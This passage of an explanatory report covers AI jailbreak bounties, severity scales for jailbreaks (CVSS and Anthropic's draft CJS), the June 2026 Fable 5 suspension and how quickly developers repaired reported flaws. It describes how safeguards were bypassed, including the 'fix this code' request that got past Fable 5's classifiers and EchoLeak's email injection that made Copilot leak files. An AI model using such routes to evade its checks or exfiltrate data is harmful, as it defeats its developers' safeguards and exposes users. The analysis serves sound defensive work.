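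Other buyers of jailbreaks can reach a different result. Mozilla's bounty programme, 0DIN, reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) that 11 jailbreaks it already knew of worked on Fable 5 on the first day. This does not contradict Anthropic's result, since 0DIN buys jailbreaks that fall well short of universal. 0DIN also has a commercial reason to emphasise how many it holds. But the number that worked had fallen from 130 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8, which suggests that Anthropic's safeguards had improved against known methods.

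### What a winner shows

A winning entry shows that at least one jailbreak gets past the safeguard, but not how many others do. One way to estimate the total is a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose two groups of testers work separately. The first finds 10 distinct jailbreaks and the second finds 8, including 4 that the first also found. The second group has therefore found 40% of the first group's jailbreaks. If it has also found 40% of all jailbreaks, its 8 imply a total of about 20.

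The estimate will be too low if some jailbreaks are much easier to find than others, because both groups will find the easy ones. A low estimate is still better than none, but a developer can make one only if it keeps accepting reports after the first success. In its first three rounds, OpenAI promised the main prize only to the first winner, which gave later finders little reason to submit. A developer that wants to know how many jailbreaks remain should pay for every distinct method and pay a smaller amount for each independent rediscovery.

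Winning a bounty is also weak evidence of how much harm a jailbreak could do. Disguising a request or its answer can make the model less capable. Anthropic tested two such attacks on difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. A jailbreak that produces confident but wrong instructions is much less dangerous than its checklist score might suggest.

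### How contests go wrong

A contest with a narrow scope can miss serious jailbreaks that involve other subjects or products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a recent universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's continuing jailbreak bounty covers biology, so that jailbreak could not have won its main prize. The GPT-5.5 round also covered only the Codex desktop app, so a jailbreak that worked only in ChatGPT would not have qualified.

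The choice of questions affects the result even within one subject. In Anthropic's 2024 contest, only four reports contained a passing answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest. A developer could make its model look much safer by choosing ten hard questions. Anthropic recommends choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered. Outside specialists could check this without publishing the questions.

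Short contests can miss jailbreaks. Anthropic would have reported no winner if it had ended its public test after five days. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to contests that last only a month or two and cover a particular product, because someone who finds a jailbreak a week after the deadline has nowhere to submit it. Both companies now run continuing private programmes, which largely solve this problem for people accepted into them.

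**Disputed rejections.** The developer usually judges the entries and has a reason to be harsh, because it can advertise a contest that nobody won. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite forum users who complained that participants in the GPT-5.5 round had no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. Participants bound by a secrecy agreement also cannot show the jailbreak to others and ask whether the decision was fair.

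Developers can also have good grounds for rejecting a claim. SecurityWeek's Kovacs reports that Anthropic examined a researcher's public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 and found that some of the answers came from another source. That source might have been Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that receives suspicious requests from Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the rest of the answers contained only general information that was already public. The public had no independent judge to settle the matter.

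Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their marking rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the developer would include such decisions in its published statistics. But publishing a detailed checklist for a weapons question could help an attacker, and contestants can write answers to fit it. A developer could instead publish the pass mark and a harmless worked example, and show the real checklist only to the expert.

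**Floods of reports.** Jailbreak contests could attract a flood of AI-written reports like the one Hale describes at GitHub. They are somewhat better protected, because the developer can check whether a jailbreak works by looking up the exchange in its logs. In 2024 Anthropic required contestants to include the identifiers of the reported messages and allowed only one resubmission. It still discarded 28 of the 113 reports, mostly because they were not applicable or attacked the wrong subject.

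Free access to a model attracts people who have no interest in jailbreaking it. Anthropic therefore counts attempts only from users whose requests its classifiers refuse more than 5% of the time. It also replaced contestants' general credits with access to a special version of the model.

Banning AI from the contests would make them less realistic, because real attackers can use it too. Some entrants were already using language models to develop attacks in 2024. The developer should judge a report on whether it describes a new method that works, even if an AI wrote it.

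### The UK principles

In September 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute published joint advice on bounty and disclosure programmes for jailbreaks, which they call "safeguard bypasses". They distinguish the two kinds of programme. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses* presents the advice as an attempt to find out how far cybersecurity methods can help.

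Their advice draws partly on the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, a contest run by a model-testing company in which participants attack AI agents. According to Professional Security, the AI Security Institute collaborated on the challenge and helped judge it. A government judge has less reason than a developer to hide a successful attack, so using one could also address some of the complaints about scoring in the private contests.

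Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists three principles:

- The scope should be clear, so that participants know what counts as success.
- The developer should review its safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before the programme opens.
- Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing a conversation.

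Anthropic's contests, with their fixed questions and message identifiers, follow the first and third principles fairly closely. The second saves money, since a developer that skips its own review will pay outsiders for flaws its staff could have found. It also makes the result easier to interpret, because entrants spend their time on weaknesses the developer does not already know about.

The agencies left several questions open, including what incentives participants need, how public a programme should be, and how developers should cooperate on attacks that work on more than one model. They welcomed the new bounties but warned that a bounty does not automatically make a model safer. Sorting and managing the reports can take a lot of work, and a developer without sound basic security practices may mishandle what it receives. The 113 reports Anthropic received in 2024 could each answer ten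 questions, so even that small, invited group could have produced more than 1,000 answers to mark.

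## Judging how serious a reported flaw is

Once a developer has confirmed a report, it has to decide how fast to act, whom to warn and whether to restrict the model in the meantime. Security teams call this triage. Developers can't fix every jailbreak, so they can't avoid triage. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt.

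Triage is harder when the people involved don't share a measure of severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a flaw one developer puts in its top category might barely interest another. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed so sharply about one jailbreak that Anthropic had to withdraw its newest models for more than two weeks.

### Why CVSS fits model behaviour poorly

CVSS, the software industry's 0-to-10 severity scale, works fairly well for the email assistant that forwards private files. An analyst can record that the attacker needs a network connection but no account, that the victim has to ask for a summary, and that secrets leak. If she also rates the attack as simple, version 3.1 gives a score of 6.5, or "medium". But CVSS has no field for the attack's success rate, which is about 15%. She could count the model's unpredictability as a complication, which lowers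 the score to 5.3, but a flaw that worked 1% of the time would then get the same score.

The biology student's jailbreak, which produces advice on growing a pathogen, scores 0.0 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The formula gives zero to any flaw that doesn't harm a system's secrets, data or operation, however many people the advice might kill. Spring and colleagues gave the maximum score, 10.0, to a weakness in the standard training method because they assumed the worst case was a car crash. The score therefore depends heavily on whether the analyst can describe the harm as damage to a computer system.

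CVSS is also an unreliable guide to which software flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. The score leaves out whether attackers are using a flaw and whether they can reach the affected system. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and adopted a set of decision rules instead. A separate system estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days.

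### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with safety classifiers that block many requests related to hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A way around Fable 5's classifiers could therefore be a very serious flaw.

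Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found that they could get Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities despite those classifiers. They reportedly told Anthropic first (ITPro, *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*). Amazon called government officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies had also called by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

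The government and Anthropic describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and did not explain the threat. Both accounts could be true, since officials can press a company for hours without showing it their evidence.

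A written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., three days after its release.

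### What the Amazon researchers had done

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer who runs Luta Security. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the controls. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, another Anthropic model, open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with planted ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

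An attacker could use the same request. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a vulnerability before fixing it, so its patch can show an attacker where the weakness is.

Anthropic adds that in one case Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Moussouris mentions only scripts that test patches. Both may be describing the same code, because one way to test a patch is to attack the program and see whether the attack still works.

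### Whether the jailbreak was serious

Anthropic repeated the tasks on less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no hacking ability unique to Mythos and had unlocked only routine defensive work.

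Moussouris went further and denied that the researchers had bypassed a guardrail. Programmers who defend software need a model that can fix bugs, explain the fixes and write tests. In her view, removing that ability would make the model worse at defence, and attackers would turn to other models.

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and about 100 security professionals signed it. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris, who also signed, believed she was the only outside expert to have read the Amazon report. The letter is therefore better evidence that security teams do this kind of work every day with other models than of how far this technique could go.

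The government's letter gave Anthropic no technical explanation, so most of the government's case comes from officials and unnamed sources speaking to reporters. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass Mythos's level. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the controls would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

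Politics may also have influenced the decision. Kahn repeats a report that officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and resented Anthropic's choice of her as reviewer. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, questioned whether national security or hostility to Anthropic had driven the decision, and called for a law setting clear rules for testing and approving advanced models.

Anthropic and the government were partly answering different questions. Anthropic asked what the output in the report would add to an attacker's existing tools. The government seems to have asked what else people might get from a Mythos-level model now that they had a way past its classifiers. Tests on the vulnerabilities in the report can answer Anthropic's question but not the government's. To answer the government's question, somebody would have to make the same request about code with a flaw that only a Mythos-level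 model can find. If Fable 5 fixed the flaw, the jailbreak would give attackers something new.

Anthropic does not describe a test of that kind. The published evidence supports Anthropic's account of what the Amazon researchers demonstrated, which was minor. The government's broader worry was a good reason to ask for further tests, but the public evidence does not justify cutting off every user the same day.

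### The repair and its cost

White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable 5 could return, as quoted in Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to detect the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases, though an attacker can try more than once. In the remaining cases, it says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

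The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber reports that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic does not make that claim. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

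When the new classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same vulnerabilities as in the Amazon report and write the same exploit, so for those examples the classifier does little to hinder an attacker. It is useful mainly if the technique would also have worked on harder code, which nobody has publicly tested.

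The repair also makes the classifier block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic promises to reduce these false alarms but does not give their rate before or after the change, so outsiders cannot judge whether the repair was worth the extra false alarms. Moussouris had predicted that any repair would make the model less useful to defenders, and criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" after Fable 5 returned.

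### Which behaviour Anthropic means to block

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful request is less likely to get through. It calls this a safety margin and made Fable 5's larger than any earlier model's. A jailbreak that unlocks only requests within this margin gives the user something Anthropic would have allowed if its classifiers were more precise.

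Shortly after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of cybersecurity tasks in four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power system.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits or finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot. Security professionals do this work too, but Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways to limit access to trusted users.
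- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic allows much of this but blocks a large fraction as part of the safety margin.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging and fixing simple or known vulnerabilities.

The work in the Amazon report falls into three of the list's categories. Fixing known vulnerabilities is benign, finding ones that other models can find is low-risk, and developing exploits is high-risk, so Fable 5 should block it. Anthropic describes the whole report as routine defensive work, but that description depends on treating the one exploit as trivial on the grounds that weaker models could write it too.

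### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, a rating system for jailbreaks that it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. Ratings run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last.

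A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large saving of experts' time | Other tools already do as much |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | Many | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Works on the first or second try | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
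| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Already public | Needs months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at prompting a language model. A jailbreak could give an expert hacker valuable help but take a language model specialist weeks to operate. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If only one in ten of the model's suggested exploits works and the attacker needs expertise to tell which, the model has replaced less of that expertise.

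The reviewer adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the danger. If each point tripled the danger, for example, an extra point on each of two axes would make it nine times as great. But a jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability adds no danger, however easy it is to use, and adding points cannot represent multiplying by zero. Anthropic handles this case with a separate rule that stops the scoring and assigns CJS-0 if the capability gain is zero.

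Reviewers may raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output is dangerous enough by itself, the developer has no fix available soon, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another known flaw. It is unclear whether a reviewer may also raise a rating that stopped at zero. That would matter for a harmless-looking technique that no developer could block without damaging the model.

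Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, while a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

If reviewers accepted Anthropic's tests as conclusive, the Amazon technique would also get CJS-0. It was easy to use and news coverage made it widely known within days, but neither fact would count because scoring would have stopped at a capability gain of 0. A reviewer who expected the technique to work on harder code could give it a capability gain of 1 or more, and its ease of use and publicity would then raise the total. Under this scale, most of the June dispute is about the capability gain score, which people can test.

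### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, which is widely used software that records what other programs do. An attacker could send text that made Log4j contact the attacker's server, download a program and run it. According to IBM's *What is the Log4j vulnerability?*, researchers at Alibaba discovered the vulnerability on 24 November 2021, and it immediately received a CVSS score of 10.

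Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell in December 2021, and assumes that no other tool or model could have found it then. The jailbreak gets a high rating because it would have given an attacker a way into an enormous number of computers. If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell in the same code today, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model's output is the same. The vulnerability is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the attacker gains no capability.

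Log4Shell still has a CVSS score of 10 because a computer running the old software is as easy to attack as ever. CVSS rates the software flaw, while CJS rates how much a jailbreak helps someone find or use it.

### Reporting a cyber jailbreak to Anthropic

Anthropic launched a programme on HackerOne for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit one without signing an NDA, but the programme does not pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that finders may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers whose models it affects.

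Anthropic is also setting up a team to monitor its main jailbreak channels around the clock. If the company confirms a jailbreak of the highest severity, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, it promises to begin temporary countermeasures immediately. It will not count a prompt as a cyber jailbreak if it only reveals Claude's standing instructions, because Anthropic already publishes them.

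A finder can make a report easier to rate by trying the same task on two or three other models and listing the kinds of target the jailbreak worked on. Any good report also includes the number of attempts and whether the flaw is already public, which help with the other two axes. Since she needs to agree a publication date with Anthropic, she should ask for one in writing when she submits the report.

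This programme is much more open than Anthropic's private bounty for biological and chemical jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the export controls, not to the severity of the risks. Anthropic announced the programme on the day the government lifted the controls, which supports their explanation. But there is also a safety reason for treating the subjects differently, since people can't fix the human body's vulnerabilities the way they can patch software.

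### When the comparison moves

A developer deciding which jailbreaks to fix first can reasonably compare the help each one gives attackers with the help they could get from other tools. Blocking help that attackers can easily get elsewhere protects few people and inconveniences many customers. But this comparison makes one company's severity ratings depend on how careful its competitors are.

Those competitors differ widely in how well they resist attack. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tested four models under identical conditions to see how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reports that the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, while those on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. If two equally capable models both had weak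 safeguards, each developer could rate a new jailbreak CJS-0 because attackers could get the same help from the other model. Neither developer would then fix the flaw, and the public would be no safer despite the low ratings.

Anthropic compares a jailbreak with "widely available" tools, but it does not make clear whether these include rival models that someone has already jailbroken. Excluding such models would be safer because their developers may fix them, while a scanner or a downloadable model will remain available.

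Rating a flaw by comparison with currently available tools could also reward delay. If a developer leaves a serious jailbreak unrepaired for a year, newer public models may be able to do what the jailbroken model can, so the flaw would be rated lower if reassessed. Each rating should therefore include its date and the tools used for comparison. The developer can lower the priority of a repair later, but the original rating should stay on record so that outsiders can see how long a serious flaw remained open.

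If a severity score includes discoverability, meaning how easily others could find the flaw, a jailbreak scores higher when its finder posts it online than when they keep it secret. This makes sense for deciding which flaws need an immediate response, because attackers can already use a public jailbreak. But if developers used the same score to set rewards or repair dates, they would pay discreet finders less and make them wait longer for a fix. Leaving discoverability out of the reward calculation would make payments fairer.

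### Flaws beyond cybersecurity

The draft covers only cyber jailbreaks. Its four axes could apply to biology or chemistry, but capability gain would be much harder to score. A reviewer can run an exploit on an isolated computer to see whether it works. Nobody should test instructions for growing a pathogen by following them, so the reviewer has to rely on specialists' judgement. Comparing several models would also produce several sets of dangerous instructions.

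Other flaws need different measures. Biased hiring advice, for example, does not help an attacker, so a scale based on attackers' capabilities cannot rate it. The number of people affected and the size of the disadvantage would be more useful measures.

*Resilient Cyber* also notes that the draft leaves out where a customer uses the model. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's working systems than in a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries. The developer can rate the jailbreak but often cannot see what a customer has allowed the model to do, so each customer has to assess that part of the risk itself. Most organisations never did this extra work with CVSS scores for software flaws, and *Resilient Cyber* expects the same with jailbreaks.

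### Who should do the grading

Developers usually grade jailbreaks of their own models, both in bounty contests and outside them, often by rules they do not publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this encourages developers to understate severity. Anthropic had a particular reason to do so in June, when its newest models were off the market and it was reportedly exploring a public share offering.

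Anthropic's interest does not make its tests wrong, and it named the models it had compared, so others with the Amazon report could repeat the tests. Amazon's warning also deserves some weight, because an investor in Anthropic has little to gain from shutting down its best product. But very few people had the report, so the public had to choose between the accounts of Anthropic, a reviewer Anthropic had selected, and officials who had published no analysis.

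Publishing the scoring rules would help if they are precise enough. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want rules detailed enough for a specialist in cybersecurity or biosecurity to tell whether a jailbreak counts as highly severe. They suggest building on existing standards where possible, such as BioTIER for biology. Anthropic's draft provides much of this detail for cyberattacks. But its ban on lowering a rating does little to stop a biased reviewer, who can still score the capability gain as zero at the start and stop there.

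Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose appeals to an independent expert, which would be most useful for that score. The expert would need the prompt, the model's answers and the comparison tests, and could ask for a test on harder material. A finder could appeal against a rating that seemed too low, and a government could appeal against one it distrusted before acting on it.

Developers and security groups are still working out who should run the severity scale. *Resilient Cyber* warns that a scale run by AI companies would raise the same doubts as one run by software vendors to rate their own bugs. It prefers an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. OWASP is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which also covers poisoned training data and misaligned agents. *Resilient Cyber*'s author is a founding member of that project, as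 are representatives of NIST, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the system rates capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. The forum's members include OpenAI and Meta, which Anthropic's draft had not named as partners. If these companies all adopted one scale, a finder whose jailbreak worked on several models could compare the ratings and ask any company that gave a much lower one to explain why.

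## Repairing a reported flaw, and how long it takes

After confirming and rating a flaw, a developer must choose what to change. It can usually stop the reported prompt from working within days, but removing the underlying weakness may take months, and some developers never try.

### What a developer can change

| Repair | Usual time | Cost to ordinary users | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
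| Block a particular string | Hours or days | Almost none | Any rewording |
| Add or retrain a safety classifier | Weeks | More refusals of harmless requests | Requests the classifier does not recognise |
| Restrict an interface setting | Weeks to months | Slower answers or fewer options | Whatever still leaks through the interface |
| Remove a product feature | Days to months | Everyone loses the feature | The same weakness in other features |
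| Retrain the model's refusals | Months | More refusals, and perhaps changes in other abilities | New ways of asking |
| Remove the knowledge or capability | Often not before the next model | Honest users lose it too | Copies of older models |

Public cases give dates for changes to classifiers, interfaces and features. The other repair times are rough estimates, because developers seldom announce that they have blocked a string or explain why they retrained a model.

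The maker of the email assistant could start by blocking the exact message in the researcher's report, but a reworded version would still work. It could then train a classifier to spot hidden instructions, make the assistant ask before sending anything, or stop it from sending attachments. Training the model to ignore commands in other people's messages would take longer. Removing the assistant's ability to handle files makes little sense here, because customers want that feature.

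The biology student's jailbreak can be fixed in fewer ways, because the answer itself is harmful. A classifier is the practical first step, and developers can change it quickly because they don't have to change the main model. Anthropic had its new classifier for Claude Fable 5 in place within three weeks of the government's order.

OpenAI also tries to find some flaws before outsiders do. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by trial and error, that looks for ways to hijack the company's browser agent so that staff can fix the flaws before criminals exploit them.

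Removing a feature is crude but can completely block one route of attack. Amazon Q, an assistant for businesses, could leak data through links in its answers, so Amazon stopped displaying them as links, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). Microsoft suspended Tay, an early chatbot, altogether after users corrupted it with abusive messages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), which drew on interviews at 28 organisations, cites Tay as an example of suspension and notes that this may not be possible for models running on people's own devices.

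The same interviewers found no clear guidelines for patching a vulnerable model, and no obvious way to check that a patch had removed the flaw without making the model worse. Retraining can change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the report, so the developer has to repeat many of its earlier tests, which is far more checking than a patch to the photo program needs.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model would protect against prompts that nobody has thought of yet. *Dark LLMs* (Fire, Elbazis and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping bomb-making instructions and similar material out of the training data, which helps only future models. It also suggests "machine unlearning", which is meant to make a finished model forget a subject, but says researchers have yet to perfect it. Neither method fixes copies that people have already downloaded, because the developer cannot change them.

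### Reported flaws and what developers did

The cases in the next table allow a rough test of the hypothesis that developers repair flaws in the surrounding software or interface within weeks or months, but respond to flaws in what the model has learned by adding filters, deferring the repair or declining to make it. A prompt injection counts as a software flaw here if the developer could have limited what the assistant did after someone fooled it.

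| Flaw | Kind | Reported | Change | Companies that acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot leaked email through a link | Software | February 2024 | Repaired July 2024 | 1 of 1 |
| Shared caches revealed customers' prompts | Software | October 2024 | Caches separated or documentation updated by February 2025 | At least 5 of 8 |
| EchoLeak: an email made Copilot leak files | Software | January 2025 | First attempt in April, repair on Microsoft's servers in May 2025 | 1 of 1 |
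| Whisper Leak: encrypted traffic revealed a chat's topic | Software | June 2025 | Traffic disguised between August and October 2025 | 4 of 11, or 4 of 28 |
| ShadowLeak: an email made ChatGPT leak an inbox | Software | June 2025 | Repaired early August 2025 | 1 of 1 |
| Hijacking of ChatGPT Agent | Software | 2025 | Repaired within one business day | 1 of 1 |
| Misuse of ChatGPT's agent mode | Software | 4 August 2025 | Patched within two weeks | 1 of 1 |
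| Prompt injection in email agents | Software | By 2025 | None by publication | 0 of 67 |
| AgentForger: a hidden agent took orders by email | Software | 4 June 2026 | Repaired 8 June 2026 | 1 of 1 |
| Disguised text fooled language models | Model | 2021 | One partial repair by late 2023 | 1; total not given |
| ChatGPT broke its policy on describing pictures | Model | 5 December 2023 | Ruled out of scope the same day | 0 of 1 |
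| Customers' own training weakened refusals | Model | January 2025 | Bounty paid in February 2025, no repair announced | None known |
| Ben-Gurion University's universal jailbreak | Model | By May 2025 | No repair announced | None known |
| Jailbreak of several leading models | Model | April and May 2026 | No repair announced by September 2026 | None known |
| Fable 5 jailbreak | Model | June 2026 | New classifier by 1 July 2026 | 1 of 1 |

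### Prompt caching

Companies that run models save computing power by temporarily storing the results of processing a prompt in a cache and reusing them when another prompt begins the same way, which also makes the second answer start sooner. If all customers share one cache, an attacker can send a guess at someone else's prompt and learn from a fast response that the guess was right.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 companies for prompt caching. For each company, they compared 250 response times for prompts that should have been in the cache with 250 for new prompts, and reported caching only if a difference that large would almost never arise by chance. They found caching at eight companies, seven of which shared a cache among all customers. The researchers could not reconstruct an unknown prompt word by word, so an attacker would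 need a good guess at the prompt first.

The researchers reported the flaw to all eight companies in October 2024 and gave them 60 days. When they published in February 2025, they knew of at least five that had made changes, such as separating customers' caches. The changes they counted include documentation updates, so the number of companies that altered their systems may be lower.

This flaw was about as easy to repair as any in an AI product. The repair doesn't require retraining a model or refusing requests, and separate caches keep most of the speed gained from caching because unrelated users rarely send prompts with the same long opening. Even so, up to three of the eight companies may have made no changes, though one of those could have been Anthropic, which already kept organisations' caches separate and said so in its documentation.

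Fahey (2026) reports in *CacheProbe* that most providers were separating caches by account or organisation by May 2026. He asks whether a gateway, which passes many customers' requests to a provider under one account, could cause those customers to share a cache again.

### Whisper Leak

Chatbots usually send an answer a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words, but anyone watching the network can still see the size and timing of each piece. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained software to recognise from these patterns whether a person had asked about the legality of money laundering. They mixed 100 versions of that question with 11,716 unrelated ones and tested the software on 28 models. On 17 of them, it scored above 98%, where 100% is perfect recognition. A government could use the same method to find people who discuss a banned subject.

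McDonald and Bar Or began notifying companies in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft, which employed both researchers, in October. Other companies declined to act or never replied.

It is unclear how many companies McDonald and Bar Or notified. They report 28 providers, but 28 is also the number of models they tested, and only 11 companies hosted those models. The share that acted was 14% if they notified 28 providers and 36% if they notified only the 11 hosts.

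OpenAI and Microsoft now add filler of random length to each piece of an answer. On one model, this lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time or mixing in fake pieces lowered it by a similar amount on a version of the same model, but the fake pieces doubled or tripled the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or think the filler probably removes the practical risk for now, but they found that the attack improved with more data. Sending each answer in one block would reveal much less, but users would have to wait for the whole answer.

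### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. An attacker sent an ordinary-looking email that contained instructions for Copilot. When the user later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could put confidential material into the web address of an image. The user's program loaded the image automatically, sending the material to the attacker. The attack got past three defences: a classifier for hidden instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of approved websites (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025).

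The security company Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft Copilot in January 2025. Microsoft tried to repair it in April and discovered related problems in May. In Goldman (2025), *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss says the process took five months in total, which he considers very long for a flaw of this kind. He says it took time to reach the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Aim waited for the full repair before publishing. Microsoft says the flaw affected no customers.

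Novelty cannot explain all of the delay in repairing EchoLeak, because Microsoft had repaired a similar flaw in Copilot the year before. In that flaw, a prompt injection made Copilot place data from a user's inbox in a link. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024, five months after its discovery, according to *Trust No AI*. EchoLeak's high severity score did not produce a quick repair either. Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), although the National Vulnerability Database gives it 7.5.

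Microsoft changed the software around the model. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips certain links and images from incoming mail. Reportedly, customers can also stop it from using outside email in some situations, though it then misses relevant information. Gruss argues that the basic weakness behind prompt injection remains, and that removing it would take either extra controls around each agent or a new design.

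### Faster and slower repairs to agents

OpenAI has repaired several flaws in its agents much faster. ShadowLeak resembled EchoLeak but affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that can read a user's email and browse the web. OpenAI repaired the flaw in about two months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, attacked ChatGPT Agent by combining ordinary software bugs with agent hijacking, and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed those flaws within one business day.

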